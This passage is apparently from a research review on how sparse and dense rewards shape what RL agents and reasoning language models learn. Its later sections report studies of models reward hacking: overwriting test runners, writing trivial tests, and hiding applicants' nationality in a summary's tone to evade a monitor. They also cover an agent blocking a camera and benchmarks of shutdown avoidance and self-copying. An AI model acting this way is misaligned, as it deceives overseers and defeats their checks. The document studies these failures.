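After both stages, the agent would prefer a red ring to a blue one, although its most recent reward was for reaching a blue object. The full model also accounts for some features being easier to learn and for the agent confusing features with one another. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained on one object, it also predicted the choices of agents trained on two. But a version that left out the order of training did nearly as well, so order had only a small effect overall. They trained each agent only once and didn't vary how dense the reward was.

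### Experiments that vary reward density

None of these results shows that sparse reward caused the agents' goals, because none of the experiments included agents trained on a dense reward for the same task. A suitable experiment would train agents to equal skill on a sparse and a dense reward function with the same optimal policies, then test them in situations where goals that coincided in training call for different actions. A limited literature search found no experiment with game or control agents that does all of this.

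CoinRun would be a good environment for comparing the goals agents learn from sparse and dense rewards. The dense version could add a potential-based reward for getting closer to the coin. In training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so this would also reward getting closer to the end. It would therefore give the agent no extra information about which of the two the designer wanted, and any difference in the learned goals would have to come from how the agents explored and learned.

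Park, Yang and colleagues ran the closest existing test in a study of switching from a sparse reward to a potential-based dense one. They tested agents in a cross-shaped maze on two goals from training and one new goal. The table gives the agents' performance scores.

| Goal | Sparse only | Dense only | Sparse to dense, best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.9 | 67.3 | 81.9 |
| 1 | 57.8 | 69.5 | 77.2 |
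| 2 | 57.3 | 57.5 | 63.6 |

Agents trained with dense reward did at least as well as those trained with sparse reward for every goal, though the difference for goal 2 is negligible. Agents switched from sparse to dense reward did best, and in another maze they also coped best with new wall textures. These results do not support the idea that sparse reward alone helps agents generalise. However, they measure only success, so they do not show whether an agent failed because it navigated badly or because it was looking for something else.

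*SA-VLA* (Pan, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a robot policy that takes images and written instructions as input and had already learned from demonstrations. In tests with changed camera angles and starting positions, the policy completed 77.5% of tasks when trained with a reward only for success, and 83.0% when also rewarded for progress, such as moving the gripper closer to the object. A policy without any reinforcement learning completed 81.0%, but it also lacked a component for spatial information that the other two had.

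Pan and colleagues argue that sparse reward encourages a policy to rely on accidental correlations between actions and success. If so, sparse reward could make goal misgeneralisation more likely, but they did not test which goals the robots pursued when they failed. They used only two random seeds. Their progress reward also lacks the discount correction of potential-based shaping, so it may have a different optimal policy from the sparse reward.

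*Exploring Exploration* (Kosoy, Collins and colleagues, 2020) proposed a test to separate learning a route from learning a goal. Children and artificial agents would explore a maze with or without a trail of small rewards leading to the goal. They would then find the goal again, first with the same route open and then with it blocked. The researchers expected those who had followed the trail to take longer once the route was blocked. In early data from children aged four to six, those with the trail seemed to explore less, but this did not hurt their performance after the route was blocked. The paper gives no results for artificial agents.

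## Outcome rewards and step-by-step rewards in language models

Developers often use sparse rewards to train reasoning models, which are language models that write out long reasoning before they answer. This writing process is an MDP in which the state is the question plus the text so far, each action adds a token, and the reward usually comes only once the answer is complete. An outcome reward scores the final result, while a process reward scores individual steps toward it.

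### One verdict for thousands of tokens

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers of up to 32,768 tokens, and later up to 65,536. A simple rule checked each final answer, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running a program on test cases. The model also earned a reward for using the required format, but nothing graded its reasoning. Its average score on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began to write longer answers, check its work and try alternative approaches, although none of these habits earned a reward in itself.

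Some developers reward only the final answer because this is hard to cheat. *Euston* (2026), a project to stop a model from going along with users' mathematical mistakes, gives a reward of 1 if the model's final "True" or "False" is correct and 0 otherwise. Since there is no judge to flatter, the model can't raise its reward that way. But a pure guess would be right about half the time, so this reward often reinforces bad arguments.

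R1-Zero and *Euston* both use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It compares each attempt at a question with the other attempts at the same question. If the $G$ attempts earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

As *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) points out, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a fraction $q$ of correct attempts, it is

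$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

If four of eight attempts are correct, their tokens get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. If only one is correct, its tokens get +2.65 and the tokens in the seven failures get −0.38. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong, because dividing by a small standard deviation makes the advantages larger.

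PPO estimates the value of each intermediate state, so even a sparse reward produces a different learning signal at each step. GRPO estimates only the value of the starting state, using the group's average reward. It gives every token in a response the full difference between that response's reward and the average, rescaled, so the training signal is almost as coarse as the reward.

Useful steps still get credit when the algorithm compares many attempts. Suppose four of eight attempts start by factorising an equation and three of them succeed, while the other four start with a guess and only one succeeds. Successful attempts get an advantage of +1 and failed ones get −1, so three attempts push the probability of factorising up and one pushes it down, while the reverse happens for guessing.

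Within a single failed attempt, GRPO penalises good steps along with bad ones. In *Save the Good Prefix* (2026), 88% of wrong answers contained at least one correct step before the first error. The researchers also had a model continue from the correct beginnings of its own failed answers. For 8 of 30 questions, all 32 original attempts had failed but at least one continuation succeeded. They take this as a sign that models often fail because they go off course rather than because they lack knowledge. But the model had up to 1,024 extra attempts at each question, 32 from each of up to 32 beginnings. Even if the beginnings didn't help, a model with a 0.3% success rate would usually fail 32 times in a row and usually succeed at least once in 1,024 tries.

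### When every attempt fails

If all the attempts at a question earn the same reward, none differs from the average and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the question. How often this happens depends on the success rate, as does the amount of information in each verdict. Dwarkesh Podcast's *bits per sample* measures this information by the entropy of a pass-or-fail result with success rate $p$:

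$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

By comparison, showing the model the correct answer would provide $-\log_2 p$ bits.

| Success rate | Eight attempts all earn the same | Sixteen attempts all earn the same | Bits in one verdict | Bits in the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 92% | 85% | 0.08 | 0.01 |

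At a success rate of 1%, all eight attempts in a group fail 92% of the time, and the model learns nothing from them. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question, which would reduce this to 53% but takes eight times as much compute per question. The outcome reward provides the most information when the model succeeds half the time, so it helps to give the model harder problems as it improves.

Pretraining, which grades the model on every token, raises the success rate before reinforcement learning begins. When DeepSeek tried the same kind of reinforcement learning on two smaller models, neither improved much on AIME. A low success rate may have contributed, although DeepSeek also observed that these models repeated themselves as their answers got longer.

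### Information per episode

Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much information a model can get from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. A token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 carries at most about 16 bits, but once a model predicts text well, the next token provides perhaps 3 bits. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most 1 bit, and the model may have to write 10,000 tokens to get it. In that case, reinforcement learning provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than pretraining.

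Longer tasks widen the gap. Ord guesses that a software task taking a person an hour and a half might require a million tokens of output, which would reduce the rate to a millionth of a bit per token. Both figures assume a 50% success rate. At 1%, each would be about a twelfth as large.

Ord stresses that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that it may learn less. One bit about whether a program works may also be more useful than many bits about the wording of an internet comment. Partial credit could raise the limit, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finely graded score. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses OpenAI's benchmark results to estimate that using about 10,000 times more computing power for reinforcement learning improves performance as much as using 100 times more when the model answers questions.

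Ord suspects that the scarcity of information will limit the breadth of what models learn. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose individually, while a verdict on a mathematics problem mostly teaches mathematics. *bits per sample* suggests the related problem that a verdict can't show whether the model used a careful general method or a shortcut that happens to suit the type of problem. If the model tries the shortcut more often, training will reinforce it more often, and the general method may become so rare that the model never tries it.

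Both are hypotheses about which skills a model acquires. If they are right, there is less reason to think that outcome reward produces a general drive towards the outcome, since training could equally well produce a collection of habits, each tied to one kind of question.

### Rewarding each step

Uesato and colleagues proposed step-by-step feedback for language models in 2022, and Lightman and colleagues studied it further in 2023. The feedback usually comes from a process reward model, a second network that learns to score each step of a solution. In *DeepSeekMath*, a small model trained with GRPO did better on two benchmarks with step scores than with outcome scores. But reliable step scores are hard to get. According to *DeepSeekMath*, about 20% of the labels in Lightman and colleagues' dataset are wrong, even though trained annotators prepared it carefully.

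A year later, DeepSeek decided against process reward models for R1 and gave three reasons:

- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- The model learns to exploit the errors of a learned scorer, and retraining the scorer adds cost and complexity.

DeepSeek still found such models useful for ranking finished answers, and cautioned that its own failure doesn't prove the approach can't work.

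*Stop Summation* attributes much of the exploitation to standard algorithms adding up step scores. Suppose a correct solution has two steps that score 0.9 each, totaling 1.8. A wrong solution with the same two steps and a third that scores 0.2 totals 2.0, so the bad step increases its reward. The model can also pad a solution with obvious steps that score well, much as the corridor agent could keep collecting a bonus for moving right. A good step is only a means to a correct answer, so this is the problem that Marklund and colleagues describe.

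*Stop Summation*, by Cheng, Li and colleagues, proposes valuing a solution by its lowest remaining step score instead. The wrong solution would then be worth 0.2 and the correct one 0.9, and padding could never raise a solution's value. The paper reports the highest overall accuracy, 53.3%, with process and outcome rewards combined, compared with 49.3% for process rewards alone and 48.3% for outcome rewards alone. Adding a small share of outcome reward, about a tenth, also limited the exploitation and kept training stable for 500 steps.

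Potential-based shaping is another remedy. If the reward for each step were the change in the estimated probability of success, an obvious step would earn nothing, and a mistake would reduce the total reward by as much as it lowered that probability. Adding unnecessary steps would not increase the total, even if the intermediate estimates were wrong, because those estimates cancel out when the rewards are summed.

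### Partial credit

A designer can also keep a single reward at the end but make it more finely graded. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a model that solves puzzles by generating a video of the solution. In the maze task, the video must show a path from start to goal, and in FlowFree it must connect pairs of coloured points with paths that don't overlap. The model learned from videos of correct solutions, then trained with a version of GRPO using 16 attempts per puzzle.

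The graded reward for a maze multiplies a score for connecting the start to the goal by a score for respecting walls. The FlowFree reward combines four scores, weighted 0.35 for preserving the given points, 0.30 for connected regions of colour, 0.20 for filling the grid and 0.15 for valid paths between the points. Zhu and colleagues also trained with a binary reward for complete success.

| Task | Success before | After binary reward | After graded reward |
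|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 66.1% | 72.9% | 72.2% |
| FlowFree | 2.4% | 2.5% | 7.9% |

With 1,000 test puzzles for each task, the difference between the two rewards is within the range of chance on mazes but not on FlowFree. Zhu and colleagues explain that the model solved mazes often enough to learn from the binary reward but almost never solved a FlowFree puzzle.

That explanation is probably incomplete. If every FlowFree puzzle were equally hard, a success rate of 2.4% would still produce at least one success in about a third of all groups. Successes may have been concentrated on a few easy puzzles, leaving the model nothing to learn from on the rest.

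The graded reward reduces spatial sparsity by rewarding more outcomes, but it leaves the delay unchanged because both rewards arrive only when the video is finished. The FlowFree result fits Vastola and Rajan's finding that a small target slows learning much more than a long delay does.

Partial credit could also affect how soon a model starts to cheat. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a model on programming problems where it could cheat by replacing the function that runs the tests. Cheating reportedly began slightly later when the reward was proportional to the share of tests passed than when the model was rewarded only for passing all of them, but the difference was not statistically significant.

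### A signal for every token

The densest common alternative takes its signal from another model. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer and a teacher model judges each token. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (2026) gives one version of the signal for token $n$:

$$A_n = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_n \mid x, y_{<n}) - \log p_{\text{student}}(y_n \mid x, y_{<n})$$

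Here $x$ is the question and $y_{<n}$ is the answer so far. If the student gave its chosen token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher would have given it 0.6, the signal is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher would have given it only 0.05, the signal is −1.39.

Distillation works even if every attempt by the student fails. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), the teacher is the same model as the student but with extra information, and the student gets feedback on every token whether or not its final answer is right. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026), a practical guide, recommends distillation for tasks that are too hard for sparse reward, because the student needs a competent teacher but doesn't have to succeed on its own first. The student must, however, already be able to write answers in a usable form.

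*Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (2026) recommends using sparse reward to train strong models, which can discover better behaviour, and dense feedback to pass that behaviour on to smaller ones. A 1.7-billion-parameter student did better after learning from an 8-billion-parameter teacher trained with reinforcement learning than after training directly with GRPO. The teacher's reinforcement learning added 7.8 percentage points on MATH, a set of competition problems, so the benefit didn't come only from the teacher's size or the density of the feedback. DeepSeek likewise found that a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers clearly beat one of the same size trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

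These results make it harder to infer a model's goals from the density of its reward. The student never receives a score for its final answer, but it learns to imitate a teacher trained with outcome rewards. If the teacher writes as though it were pursuing a distant result, the student may learn to do the same.

### Separating horizon from density

Each token's signal in the distillation formula depends only on that token and the text before it, so this kind of training is short-sighted as well as dense. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, separate the two properties. They give two agents the same reward at every step, but train one to maximise the sum of its current and future rewards and the other to maximise only the current one. In the short-sighted method, called "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval" (MONA), the agent learns from an overseer's approval of each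 step whether that step is likely to be useful later.

In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned reward for writing valid and correct tests, and then for passing them, but nobody checked whether the tests were thorough. Suppose thorough tests earn a reward of 1 and the program then earns 0.4, while trivial tests earn 0.95 and the program then earns 1. An agent that maximises the sum prefers trivial tests (1.95 against 1.4), while one that considers only the reward for its tests prefers thorough ones (1 against 0.95).

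In the real experiment, the far-sighted agent learned to write easy tests and poor programs. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. The results held across ten random seeds.

In another experiment, the model had to rewrite each loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten version. By design, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The far-sighted agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. For example, it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent's decisions didn't depend on nationality.

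Reward was equally dense for both agents in each experiment, so density can't explain the difference. The corridor shows why the horizon matters. When the designer adds $V_*$ to the reward for each state the agent enters, the best policy at $\gamma = 0.9$ is to move back and forth between positions 3 and 4 instead of finishing. An agent that considers only its next reward does finish, because from position 4 it gets 1 for finishing and 0.9 for turning back.

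Farquhar and colleagues tested almost exactly this kind of reward in a grid world where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. They added the value function of a well-behaved policy to the reward. The short-sighted agent pushed in one box, as intended, but agents with a long enough horizon blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole.

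A short horizon is not enough if the approval depends on what happens next. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on decisions by a frozen copy of the model, the agent again learned to hide information about nationality in its summaries, because this helped the copy make better decisions. MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that hard-codes the expected outputs. And because MONA only removes an incentive, a model could still pursue long-term aims that it acquired in some other way.

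### Instrumental goals during outcome training

He et al. (2025) asked whether language models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks about behaviour such as a model avoiding shutdown, copying itself or hiding unwanted actions. A second model judges whether each answer shows the behaviour.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) applied this benchmark to 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, saved at different stages of its training. The model learned first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally from automatic verdicts on its answers.

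| Stage of training | Answers that showed instrumental behaviour |
|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% |
| After preference pairs | 38.2% |
| Outcome reward, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Outcome reward, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

More training on outcome reward therefore didn't steadily increase instrumental behaviour. Most of the early rise came before outcome training began, and the peak at step 200 may be partly chance. The neighbouring versions had rates of 34.2% and 38.2%, and one task changes the rate by 1.3 percentage points. The later decline is more convincing, because 13 tasks that showed the behaviour after training on example answers no longer did in the final model, and only 3 newly did. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% to 22.4%, although Alparslan and colleagues tested it only before and after training.

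The decline may not mean that the model lost any goals. It could have only become less likely to write about such plans. Two judge models agreed on only 55% of answers at the peak, compared with 88% for the final model. The tests also cut off answers after 1,024 tokens. If later versions reasoned for longer, as R1-Zero did, more of their answers could have been cut off before they reached a plan.

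Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model for correct solutions to mathematics or programming problems gives it little reason to gather resources or avoid shutdown. If so, what is rewarded may matter more than how dense the reward is. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to maximise its payoff in repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to betray the opponent and then made more selfish choices in other tests. The researchers did not compare sparse and dense rewards.

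### What changes along with density

Language models learn many behaviours in pretraining, before they receive any reward. In an early version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it. This made little difference to the result. The far-sighted agent still left nationality out and hid it in the tone, probably because the model already tended to avoid the subject.

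Prompts can also produce behaviour that seems to come from a goal. In one InstrumentalEval task, the model is organising a climate conference that sceptics plan to attend, and the prompt asks it to include steps people might not notice. Farquhar and colleagues told their programming model that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. They did this to leave room for improvement during training, and they believe it affected how the model explored.

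Process reward models are usually learned scorers, while verdicts on final answers usually come from a fixed rule, so a comparison between them often involves a difference in reward quality as well as density. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek avoided learned scorers, whether they graded reasoning steps or outcomes. A sparse reward can still be easy to exploit. For general questions, where DeepSeek had no fixed rule, it used a learned outcome score only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer training could lead the model to exploit the score.

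None of these studies varies density alone and then tests what the model pursues. As with game-playing agents, that would require two equally skilled groups of models whose rewards differ only in density. For language models, both groups would also have to start from the same pretrained model and use the same prompts and horizon. Researchers could then give both groups tasks where the correct answer differs from the answer that passes the check.
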